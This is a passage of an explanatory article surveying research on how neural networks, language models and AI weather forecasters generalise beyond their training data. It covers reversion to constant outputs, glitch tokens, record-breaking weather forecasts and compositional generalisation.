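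These exceptions help reconcile the two results. A sketch usually activates the network's learned directions less than a photograph does, so the biases dominate the output. Multiplying an input by a large number eventually strengthens the signal along those directions, as the speckles apparently did by accident. An input's distance from the data therefore matters less than whether the change weakens or strengthens the features the network uses. Reversion is also often partial. For example, Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network stayed fairly confident on unfamiliar pictures.

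*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) derives a similar collapse for transformers that make predictions from tables. The model receives a table's labelled rows and a new row, and its attention mechanism gives more weight to the labelled rows that seem most relevant. If the new row is so unusual that no labelled row seems more relevant than any other, the model averages over all of them. All such rows get the same prediction, so the model is only as accurate on them as a fixed guess. The paper presents this as the limit of a trend, not as an experimental result.

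### Learning from a single picture

In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) reduced coverage to a single training example, a handwritten 7. They trained networks to output an exact copy of their input. All the networks learned to reproduce the 7, but their outputs for other pictures depended on the architecture.

| Network | Typical output for a new picture |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, one or two layers | Mostly random noise |
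| Fully connected, six layers | The 7 |
| Convolutional, up to five layers | The new picture, almost unchanged |
| Convolutional, intermediate depth | The outlines of the new picture |
| Convolutional, 20 layers | The 7 |

In a fully connected network, every unit receives every value from the layer before. Zhang and colleagues derived an exact formula for the version with a single layer. We can split a new picture x into a multiple of the training picture, x∥, and a remainder at right angles to it, x⊥. The output is then

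f(x) = x∥ + Rx⊥,

where R is the matrix of random weights from which training started. Training on one picture changes the weights only along the direction of that picture, and in every other direction they keep their random starting values. A picture that resembles the 7 therefore comes out as a mixture of the 7 and noise, and one at right angles to it comes out as pure noise. This is an extreme case of a thin direction, with no data in it and no penalty to shrink the weights.

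A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in the picture. The 7 has 28 by 28 pixels, so it provides 784 overlapping patches, and the right output for each is its middle pixel. The convolutional network therefore gets hundreds of examples of the same rule from a training set that gives a fully connected network only one example. Zhang and colleagues' error bound for a one-layer convolutional network gets smaller as the number of independent patches in the picture increases. In deeper networks, smaller training pictures and larger filters both made the constant output more likely, which is consistent with this explanation.

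Depth works against copying the input because each untrained layer mixes neighbouring values. In an untrained 20-layer network, a simple classifier could no longer use the differences between pictures after about the sixth layer. Training on only one example did not restore this information, and the network learned to output a 7 for every input. A 20-layer convolutional network trained on 60,000 handwritten digits did learn to copy its input, even for patterns that look nothing like digits. Fully connected networks trained on the same digits copied new digits well but failed on other patterns. The architecture therefore partly determines which inputs a training set covers.

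The experiment also shows how reverting to a constant can make a model copy its training data. If there is only one training example, the best constant guess is that example. With thousands of examples and squared error, the best constant is their average, which may look like none of them. Reversion to a constant therefore doesn't explain how image generators can copy one picture out of thousands.

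### Language models in unfamiliar contexts

A sentence can be unfamiliar even if all its words are common. In *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, Bau and Andreas (2021) studied sentences that take an unexpected turn, such as "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate". A model could predict what comes next from "ate" alone, or ignore "ate" and predict from the rest of the sentence. Bau and Andreas trained small models on English, Finnish, Mandarin and artificial languages, then gave them sentences ending in a common word that was very unlikely in that position.

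The last word alone predicted the models' behaviour better than the rest of the sentence did in English and the artificial languages, while the reverse was true in Finnish and Mandarin. A blend of the two predicted it better than either. Bau and Andreas made the blend by raising the two sets of probabilities to suitable powers, multiplying them and rescaling the result, which favours words that fit both the last word and the earlier text. In several cases the blend matched a model almost as well as a second network trained on the same data did. They chose the powers using the test sentences themselves, so this probably overstates the fit somewhat. Still, the models had no data on the combination of last word and earlier text, and they relied on what they had learned about each part instead of behaving erratically.

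When Bau and Andreas randomly replaced words during training on the artificial languages, the models relied slightly more on the earlier text. This makes sense, since the last word had become less reliable.

A model may also understand a request but lack the facts to answer it. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) created this situation with 95 questions that asked for more facts than exist, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. It classified each item in the answers as correct, invented or repeated. Models almost always gave correct items first, then invented some, then repeated earlier ones.

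The same order appeared in a comparison of weaker and stronger models. The Pythia models come in eight sizes, all trained on the same data in the same way. Small ones mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones gave more correct answers but also invented more. On questions about people who don't exist, the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion weights to over 30% in larger ones. One Pythia model went through the same change during training, repeating itself at first and inventing more later.

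Attempts to suppress one fallback often strengthened another. When Ivgi and colleagues made token choice more random, models repeated themselves less but invented more facts and gave fewer correct answers. Nearly all the models trained to follow instructions invented more when told to list only facts they were sure of. The pattern persisted when the prompt gave no number, so asking for 25 items was not the whole cause.

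The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024. One of the strongest, the instruction-trained Llama 3 70B, already departed from the pattern. It gave fewer items of every kind and often stopped early or changed the subject, but about half of the items it gave were still invented.

Ivgi and colleagues also searched the outputs for passages copied from the training data and found none. This is some evidence against the idea that language models copy training text whenever they lack the relevant knowledge. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that copying has other causes and is more common when the input itself is out-of-distribution.

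What a language model invents depends on its fine-tuning, the further training that developers usually give it on a smaller set of example questions and answers. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that if the model already has the knowledge a fine-tuning question requires, it learns to use it. If not, it can still reduce its error by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like, and it then makes the same kind of blind guess on new unfamiliar questions.

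In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For the first copy, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the second, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. Both copies favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% each for B and C.

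Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on trivia questions, with "I don't know" as the target answer for the unfamiliar ones. The model learned to give this answer more often as new questions became less familiar. Another version was trained on equally many "I don't know" answers that were not tied to unfamiliar questions, and how often it gave this answer did not depend on familiarity. The difference therefore came from which questions had "I don't know" as their target. This is a form of reversion to a constant in which the constant comes from the unfamiliar part of the fine-tuning data rather than the training data as a whole.

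### Tokens with almost no training

A token can be in a model's vocabulary but rare in its training data. Developers usually build the vocabulary before they train the model, often from a smaller and different collection of text, so a string that was common in that collection can be almost absent from the training data. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which has its own token in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Some later models reuse this vocabulary, but their training has hardly adjusted the numbers that represent the token, so the token can trigger garbled or invented output.

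Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, detected these under-trained tokens from the weights. In many models, a token's input embedding receives useful updates only when the token appears in the training text, so the embeddings of unused tokens stay near their small starting values or shrink towards zero. They prompted each model to repeat the 2% of tokens that its weights suggested were most likely to be under-trained, and counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1% every time. Confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. For OLMo, whose training data are public, the measures from the weights also closely matched how often each token had occurred in training.

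A comparison between three models shows the effect of coverage more directly. Pythia 6.7B, GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo 7B use essentially the same vocabulary, which GPT-NeoX's developers built from that model's training data. Pythia was trained on the same data, but OLMo was trained on a different collection. Land and Bartolo confirmed 14 under-trained tokens in Pythia, 10 in GPT-NeoX and 178 in OLMo. Pythia and OLMo are similar in size, so size is unlikely to explain the difference.

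The problem persists in newer models. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models to repeat every token in their vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. Llama 3.1 8B failed at least one of these tests on 17% of its tokens, and Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, on 12%. These shares are much higher than Land and Bartolo's because the tests are broader. They also don't measure under-training alone, because a model receives each token as a single unit and can miscount the letters of even a common one.

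Tang and colleagues repaired an average of 85% of the faulty tokens across ten models without changing the models. They replaced each faulty token with several tokens that spell the same text and that the model handles better. For example, one model described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts, but correctly described a library of icons when the name had a space in the middle. The model had the relevant knowledge but could not use it when the name was a single token. Two inputs that look nearly identical to a reader can differ greatly in coverage, depending on how they are split into tokens.

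### What decides which behaviour appears

A model's output far from its data depends heavily on its architecture. The overconfidence that Hein and colleagues found in ReLU networks, whose signals can grow without limit, does not occur in all classifiers. They proved that a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near particular training examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far from every example.

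*Exactness at Inference* explains the conflict between divergence and reversion to a constant in similar terms. Many networks use normalisation layers to rescale their internal values, which stops those values from growing indefinitely, and softmax keeps the final probabilities between 0 and 1. With these limits, a distant input may have little effect on the output, which then depends mostly on the biases. Softmax doesn't prevent overconfidence, though, because it can still produce probabilities close to 100%. The paper also argues that reversion can be more dangerous than divergence, because people are less likely to question a plausible middling value than one that is obviously too large.

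When a model does revert to a constant output, its training data and objective determine that constant, so developers can try to make it a cautious one. Kang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer, with 1 point for the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so a network that has reverted to predicting the average rewards will decline. On four image data sets, these networks declined more often as the images became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers almost never declined and scored much worse on the least familiar images.

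The same arithmetic worked for language models in 2024 experiments by Kang and colleagues. They gave a model 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random choice among four letters scored −1.75 on average. As questions became less familiar, the model guessed more often if declining also scored −3, and declined more often if declining scored 0. For image networks, this approach works only if an unfamiliar input weakens the signal. A picture that strengthens it, as the speckled faces did, can still produce a confident but wrong answer.

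## Can a weather model forecast a storm stronger than any it has seen?

Weather is a good test of generalisation because researchers can measure a storm's strength and remove chosen storms from the training data. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. An AI model predicts the state of the atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead from its present state, and repeats this step to forecast several days. Physics-based models instead solve equations for the motion of the air, which apply to record storms as much as to ordinary ones.

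In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI model could learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones. They retrained FourCastNet, one of the first AI weather models, on data without strong tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons).

### Removing strong storms from the training data

A tropical cyclone is stronger when the air pressure at its centre is lower. From the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, Sun and colleagues removed the moments when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all storms in Categories 3 to 5, the top three on the hurricane scale, and a quarter of the data. Because training on less data could itself make forecasts worse, they also made a control set by removing the same number of moments at random while keeping all the strong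 storms. Two more sets left out strong storms in only one region, the western Pacific in one and the North Atlantic in the other. They trained five networks with different random starting weights on each of these four sets and on the complete data, for a total of 25.

The test covered 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, defined here as a pressure below 970 hectopascals in ERA5. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states. One of the storms was Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in one day in 2023. Networks trained on the complete data or the control data forecast this strengthening about a day late, but nearly all their forecasts reached Category 5. Networks trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, and the pressure in their forecasts stayed above 980 hectopascals for all five days.

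The other storms gave similar results. When a forecast started a day before the storm crossed the 988 threshold, the networks trained without strong storms had some skill for about a day. After that, the forecast storm strengthened much more slowly, and its pressure barely fell below 980. When a forecast started a day after the crossing, the storm was already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, and the networks forecast that it would weaken. This resembles reversion to a constant, except that the forecasts drifted towards the edge of the training range rather than its average. A few forecasts reached 970, but only because they had become unstable and were about to break down.

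The control networks did about as well as those trained on the complete data, so the smaller amount of data can't explain the failure. The usual scores wouldn't have revealed it either, because the networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. A forecaster would have received a plausible prediction of a moderate storm, with no sign that anything was wrong.

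The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many pressures below 988 hectopascals, because storms outside the tropics often reach them, but these examples did not help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, and their strongest winds blow close to the centre. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, and their winds are less closely tied to central pressure. The training data therefore covered the low pressures, but not in combination with the winds and moisture of a tropical cyclone. As in the regression example with two correlated features, the direction with little data was a combination of variables.

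Sun and colleagues also considered whether the networks failed because they hadn't learned the physics of cyclones. In a real cyclone, the inward pull of the pressure difference nearly balances the outward forces from rotation. The forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, but they did so whether or not the training data contained strong storms. The missing examples therefore seem to be the main cause of the failure.

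Sun and colleagues tested only one model on one kind of weather, and they acknowledge that other extremes may be easier to learn from weaker examples. But *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment with a similar result in a much simpler system, a set of chaotic equations. A network trained on the system's full range of behaviour reproduced it almost perfectly, but did very poorly on any part left out of its training.

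### Learning from storms in other places

Networks trained without strong storms in one ocean forecast that ocean's strong storms much better than networks trained without strong storms anywhere. They predicted that every storm tested there would strengthen, often to well below 970 hectopascals. On 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the networks trained without strong storms from that ocean matched those trained on the complete data. They may have done worse on the other 10 only because they had fewer strong storms to learn from, since the western Pacific accounts for about half of the data removed when strong storms were excluded everywhere. Sun and colleagues found this transfer between oceans surprising, because the inputs implicitly reveal location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

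They call this kind of transfer "translocation", which means applying what a model learned from events in one place to a similar event in a place where none had occurred. They use "extrapolation" to mean learning about a strong event from weaker ones.

On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm of rain, about one and a half years' worth (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). In ERA5, which averages over larger areas, the peak was 60 mm in 12 hours for a square 100 km on a side around the city. The highest value for that square in the training data of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, was 33 mm. Yet GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*).

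During the storm, the humidity near Dubai and the wind from the south had each been matched before, but together they carried more moisture northwards than at any time in the local training data. Elsewhere between 20 and 50 degrees north, the training data contained many storms of the same type with as much rain or more, and Sun and colleagues suggest that GraphCast learned from those. They also measured which inputs affected its rainfall forecast for Dubai, and found that some were as far away as the eastern Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. This is fairly indirect support, because it shows which inputs affected the forecast, not which training examples shaped the weights. Removing the similar storms and retraining would be a proper test, but it was too expensive for GraphCast.

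Coverage can't be the whole explanation, though. FuXi, another AI model trained on ERA5, got the timing and location of the Dubai storm about right, but its five-day forecast stayed below the old maximum of 33 mm. GraphCast itself did poorly on the five heaviest rainstorms of the same type from 2020 to 2023, each with more than 90 mm in 12 hours. Sun and colleagues think this is partly because such storms are rare and partly because neural networks have difficulty learning fine detail, so they tend to blur sharp peaks.

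### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Retraining takes a lot of computing, so most tests of extreme weather use existing models and check their forecasts of new records as they occur. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues carried out the first global test of this kind in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). For each grid point and calendar month, they took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, then looked for later values that broke these records. In 2020 alone, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting neighbouring points and successive times separately.

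Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models mostly had smaller errors across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on records of all three kinds at almost every forecast length. The AI models also forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the values the models can predict, and conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

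Two studies from October 2026 dispute this conclusion: *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues). Both point out that the AI models in the earlier test were deterministic, so each produced a single forecast rather than a range of possibilities. The models were trained to minimise that forecast's squared error, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all possible outcomes.

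Suppose a town's record temperature is 40°C. On 30 days out of 100, conditions favour a heatwave. It arrives on 10 of those days and brings 43°C, while every other day reaches 37°C. A physics-based model might predict 43°C on all 30 days. An AI model that minimises squared error would predict the average for those 30 days, which is 39°C, below the record.

| Forecast for the 30 days | Average squared error over all 100 days | Error on the 10 record days |
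|---|---|---|
| Physics-based model: 43°C | 7.2 | None |
| AI model: 39°C | 2.4 | 4°C too low |

The AI model is better overall, but it looks much worse on the record days and never forecasts a record. Both forecasts contain the same information, though. Anyone with past forecasts of either kind, and the temperatures that followed, could work out that the chance of 43°C on such a day is one in three.

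Averaging can also make errors grow with the size of the record. Van Velthoven and colleagues give the example of a forecast that follows a bell curve with a mean of 41°C and a standard deviation of 1°C. If these odds are exactly right, 41°C is the best possible average. Days that end above 40°C average 41.3°C, so the forecast looks 0.3°C too low on those days. It looks 1.5°C too low on days above 42°C and 2.4°C too low on days above 43°C. The gap grows because each higher threshold excludes more of the cooler outcomes that the forecast correctly took into account. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that this happens to any ideal forecast of an average. A model could still have a cap, but larger errors on bigger records aren't enough to establish one.

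Judging forecasts only on days that turned out extreme favours a model that predicts extremes too often, because its false alarms don't count. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases in which the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. This makes it less likely that the choice of cases explains the whole result.

The argument about averages also does little to weaken the evidence from the storm-removal experiment. The control networks had the same design and training objective as the networks trained without strong storms, but they did forecast Category 5 cyclones.

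### Comparing probabilities instead of single forecasts

Probabilistic models avoid the problem by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. If 15 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the model gives a record a probability of 30%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a record and 0 for no record, so lower scores are better. In the example above, forecasting a one in three chance of a record on each of the 30 risky days scores 0.067, while forecasting a certain record on each of them scores 0.2. False alarms count because the score includes every day.

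Wessel and colleagues compared two probabilistic AI models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. For record heat three days ahead, GenCast's Brier score was 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherNext 2's was 24% better. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the observed records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 11% to 21% for GenCast and 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. During the European heatwave of July 2022, the temperature in London was above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble even 12 hours ahead, while the AI models gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

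Part of this gap arises because the physics-based ensemble's forecasts of surface temperature are too similar to one another. Weather services usually adjust these forecasts statistically before using them. After a simple adjustment of this kind, the ensemble missed 9% to 16% of records, about as few as the AI models. Its Brier score for records was still worse than theirs, partly because it now predicted records too often.

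Van Velthoven and colleagues found more mixed results. They tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022, raising the threshold step by step above the old record. Their main score covers both the probability of exceeding the threshold and the size of the excess. Two days ahead, the AI models were 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble on heat at the old record, and 55% to 62% better at a threshold two standard deviations above it. The standard deviation here measures the normal variation in a month's highest temperature. The AI models were also mostly better on cold. On wind, one AI model did worse throughout, and two others lost their advantage at the highest thresholds in longer forecasts.

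The AI models' large advantage on extreme heat is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it looks. Only 28 cases in the year exceeded the highest heat threshold, and some of these probably belonged to the same heatwave. The AI models gained most of their advantage by raising fewer false alarms. Three of the four scored worse than the physics-based ensemble on the 28 cases that did exceed the threshold. The cold results are more convincing because all four scored better than the ensemble on the extremes that occurred.

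### Which record of the weather is right?

ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of the weather at each moment, are both imperfect accounts of what happened. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 in both. The AI models clearly did better when the operational analysis was used as the truth, but it was also the data used in their final training. With ERA5 as the truth, the results depended on the score and the time of day. The AI models also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, a more independent check, by 7% to 19% on the Brier score for records.

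The two October studies even disagree about whether the physics-based ensemble predicts too few or too many heat records. Wessel and colleagues found that heat records occurred about one and a half times as often as it predicted. Van Velthoven and colleagues, using ERA5, found that it predicted the most extreme heat records about eight times too often. They suggest that a mismatch may affect the ensemble's results, because the thresholds come from ERA5 and the ensemble's own climate is slightly different.

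The same problem affects the earlier test of single forecasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated a version of it for 2020 on a coarser grid. For two-day forecasts of the heat records in ERA5, the typical error measured against ERA5 was 1.4°C for GraphCast and 2.3°C for HRES. When they measured the same forecasts of the same events against the operational analysis, GraphCast's error was still 1.4°C, but HRES's fell to 0.9°C. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors against both data sets, so the earlier finding seems more secure for wind than for temperature.

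Single AI forecasts may also contain more information about extremes than their muted values suggest. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Van Velthoven and colleagues, 2026) used the same statistical method to convert each model's single forecasts into probabilities. The AI forecasts then often did better than HRES on extremes. However, the method fits the conversion to the same data used for the evaluation, so a forecaster could not count on the full improvement in future.

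Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies in November 2026 and still concluded that physics-based models generally forecast record-breaking events better than AI models do. They left out studies that had not yet been peer-reviewed, and almost all the record tests they found used deterministic models. Physics World reports that the researchers who ran the original test are now evaluating probabilistic models too.

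### Better tracks but weak peak winds

Training data may cover the paths of cyclones much better than their peak strength. A storm's path depends mostly on common large-scale winds, while its peak strength depends on conditions near the centre that occur only in strong storms. This would explain why FourCastNet could still predict the paths of Category 5 storms after training without any.

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in newer probabilistic models, which had strong cyclones in their training data. They studied 178 tropical cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and from 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted positions better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 with enough data to compare, and GenCast did so for 78%. But both models underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based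 ensemble's peak winds were within 10% of the operational analysis on average.

The weak winds may partly come from the training data. ERA5 underestimates the winds of tropical cyclones, and both models learned from it before their final training on the operational analysis, which has stronger winds. The distribution of wind strengths in their forecasts stayed closer to ERA5 than to the operational analysis. More examples from ERA5 would probably not correct this, because their winds are too weak.

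FGN and GenCast had learned that lower pressure goes with stronger wind, even though they underestimated how extreme both would become. The rank correlation between a storm's lowest pressure and its strongest wind was −0.83 in FGN's forecasts and −0.84 in GenCast's, compared with −0.88 in the operational analysis.

The review by Messori and colleagues includes a similar case from outside the tropics. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States, and the temperature in one place fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and location better than operational physics-based models did, but they did not reproduce the sharp change in temperature.

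### Local records and events that are new everywhere

A record at one location may not be new to a model trained on the whole world. A temperature of 25°C could break the March record in London and still be ordinary there in July, or in Madrid in May. The record-breaking studies define records separately for each place and calendar month, which is why they find hundreds of thousands in a single year. Many of these cases probably resemble weather elsewhere in the training data, as Van Velthoven and colleagues and Messori and colleagues point out. A model could therefore forecast local records well through translocation and still fail in the way FourCastNet did.

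| Test | What was new | Similar events in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, strong cyclones removed everywhere | Strong tropical cyclones | None in the tropics |
| Sun and colleagues, strong cyclones removed in one ocean | Strong cyclones in that ocean | Yes, in other oceans |
| Sun and colleagues, Dubai rainfall | Such heavy rain in that region | Yes, in other regions |
| Zhang and colleagues, Wessel and colleagues, Van Velthoven and colleagues | A record for one place and month | Probably in many cases |
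| Chalumeau and colleagues | Individual cyclones | Yes |

Only the first of these tests removed all comparable events, and it used an older deterministic model. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out limits to extrapolation, and suggest removal experiments as one way to study them. Repeating Sun and colleagues' experiment with a probabilistic model, which represents a range of outcomes, would show whether it gives any realistic probability to a Category 5 storm after training on only weak ones.

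The closest thing to a test of this so far concerns rainfall in southeast Texas. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, built StormGen, a diffusion model that generates possible continuations of a storm from its first hours. They removed from the training data the 96 storm sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. StormGen then generated 32 continuations of each. For a typical removed storm, 34% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and its real peak, and this share did not fall steadily as the storms became more severe.

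For Harvey, StormGen started from a single hour of rain and produced 64 continuations. Their median rainfall over the next 24 hours in two Houston watersheds was 268 mm, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. So unlike FourCastNet, the model was not limited to the storm strengths in its training data, and if anything it forecast too much rain. Tsao and colleagues report that StormGen generally makes storms too long and too wet.

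But StormGen had an easier task than a forecasting model, because it was told to generate an extreme storm, while FourCastNet had to predict one from the state of the atmosphere. StormGen's output is a set of scenarios for planning flood defences, and Tsao and colleagues caution that it needs calibration before anyone uses it to estimate how often such storms occur. The removal rule applied to combinations of duration and peak rainfall, so the remaining data may still have included some very long storms and some very intense ones. If it did, StormGen could have produced a new extreme by combining two familiar properties.

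## Can a model combine familiar parts in ways it has not seen?

A model that can combine familiar parts doesn't need a training example near every input. Suppose a model must look up two symbols in a table to get a hidden result, then look up that result and a third symbol in another table to get the answer. With 50 symbols, there are 125,000 possible inputs (50 × 50 × 50), but each table has only 2,500 entries, so someone who knew the structure could solve the task with 5,000 facts. A ten-step version has about 5 × 10¹⁸ possible inputs and only 25,000 table entries. Each extra step multiplies the number of inputs by 50 but adds only 2,500 entries, so composition might avoid the exponential growth in training data that high-dimensional tasks can require.

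Combining familiar parts is difficult because training examples often show only the input and the final answer, so the model has to discover the parts for itself. Even when a part is obvious to people, a model may not use it in new places. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) describes a standard test of this in SCAN, a data set of simple commands. The verb "jump" appears in the training data only as a one-word command, and the test then uses it in longer ones. Anyone who understands "walk twice" can follow "jump twice", but it is an open question when transformers can do the same.

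### Swapping parts that behave alike

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, worked out which new inputs a model can solve if all it does is swap parts that behaved alike in training. They call two parts functionally k-equivalent if the training data contain at least k contexts (the rest of the input) in which both appear, and both give the same answer in every context they share. In their substitution graph, every possible input is a point, and a line joins two inputs if swapping equivalent parts turns one into the other. The k-coverage of a training set is the training examples plus every input that a chain of such swaps can reach from them.

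A two-step task with five training examples shows how this works. AB1 and CD1 both give red, AB2 gives blue, and CD3 and EF3 both give green. The training data never include the result of the first step.

| First two symbols | Followed by 1 | Followed by 2 | Followed by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | red (seen) | blue (seen) | green |
| CD | red (seen) | blue | green (seen) |
| EF | red | blue | green (seen) |

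AB and CD give the same answer when followed by 1, the only context they share, so they are equivalent at k = 1. Replacing AB with CD in AB2 gives CD2, which should therefore be blue as well. CD and EF give the same answer when followed by 3, so CD2 can in turn be changed to EF2, even though AB and EF never share a context. With these replacements, the five training examples cover all nine inputs. At k = 2, no two parts share enough contexts to be equivalent, so only the five training examples are covered. An input that starts with GH, which never occurs in training, is outside the coverage at every k.

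Agreement in one shared context is weak evidence that two parts have the same hidden result. With 50 symbols and tables filled at random, about 2% of all pairs of parts have the same hidden result and always agree. Of the other 98%, about 2% agree in any given context by coincidence. So if two parts agree in the only context they share, the chance that this is a coincidence is about 50%. If they agree in two contexts, the chance falls to about 2%.

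Chang and colleagues tested the idea on a version of GPT-2 with 96 million weights. They filled the tables at random so that the model could not rely on other regularities, such as two symbols giving the same result in either order. They used 50 symbols and 70% of the entries in each table, which allow about 61,000 inputs, and trained the model on 10,000 of these. The main test used 2,000 new combinations of familiar entries. All of them were in the 1-coverage, and would have been with only 5,000 training examples, but this did not guarantee correct answers. The model soon learned to solve the inputs with many shared contexts, while accuracy on those with few lagged behind even after very long training. On another 2,000 inputs, each of which needed at least one table entry missing from training, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50.

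Parts with the same hidden result had similar values inside the model, and the more contexts they shared in training, the more similar the values were. Replacing these values with those from another input changed the answer to match that input, so the model was evidently using them. A measure of coverage based on raw symbols would miss this similarity, since AB and CD have no symbol in common. The model represented them as similar only where the training data contained evidence that they were equivalent.

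### How much data swapping needs

Chang and colleagues also proved how much data a model of this kind needs in order to solve every new combination of familiar entries in a two-step task. For a vocabulary of n symbols, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of examples is about

n^c, with c = 2.5 − 0.5/k.

A rough argument gives the same exponent. If the training set contains N of the n³ possible inputs, each input is present with probability p = N/n³. Two parts with the same hidden result share any given context with probability p², so they share np² of the n contexts on average. When np² is small, the chance that they share at least k contexts is roughly (np²)^k. About n parts lead to each hidden result, and each must share at least k contexts with at least one other to join the chain, so n(np²)^k must be at least about 1. Solving for N gives the exponent.

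Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the number of table entries by 4 and the number of possible inputs by 8. If the model needs two shared contexts, c is 2.25 and the data it needs grow by a factor of 4.8. Swapping therefore needs much less data than training on every combination, but more than learning the tables directly.

Chang and colleagues measured an exponent of 2.26 for the two-step task and 2.58 for a three-step task. The exponents stayed about the same when they varied the size of GPT-2 from 68 million to 1.5 billion weights. Mamba, which works quite differently from a transformer, also gave a two-step exponent within the range the theory allows. For this kind of generalisation, a bigger model doesn't seem to make up for missing data.

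Swapping parts can fail when a symbol affects the answer in two ways. If the second symbol of the input goes into both tables, AB and CD can have the same hidden result but lead to different answers, because B and D also affect the answer directly. Pairs with the same hidden result are therefore safe to swap only if they also share their second symbol. GPT-2 failed to generalise fully on this task under standard training, even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible inputs, and increasing its size to 1.5 billion weights helped little. After 36,000 passes through the data it reached 96% accuracy, but it still stored a separate version of the hidden result for each second symbol.

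Models need much of this data because they have to infer the hidden result, so showing it to them should help. In chain-of-thought, a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. When Chang and colleagues trained models to do this, the exponent for the three-step task fell from 2.58 to 1.76, which means that doubling the vocabulary takes about 3.4 times as much data instead of 6 times. Tasks with two, three and five steps had nearly the same exponent, presumably because the model could learn each step separately. Models also did better on the task where one symbol acts in two ways, but still did not solve it completely.

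These limits apply only to swapping. Chang and colleagues point out that a model could also learn general properties of an operation, such as that the order of its inputs doesn't matter, or reuse one operation at several steps. Real tasks have many such regularities, but random tables are designed to exclude them. To pass the SCAN test, for example, a model has to learn what "twice" does to any verb. It can't treat "jump" and "walk" as interchangeable, because they never call for the same action.

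### Chains of thought on unfamiliar problems

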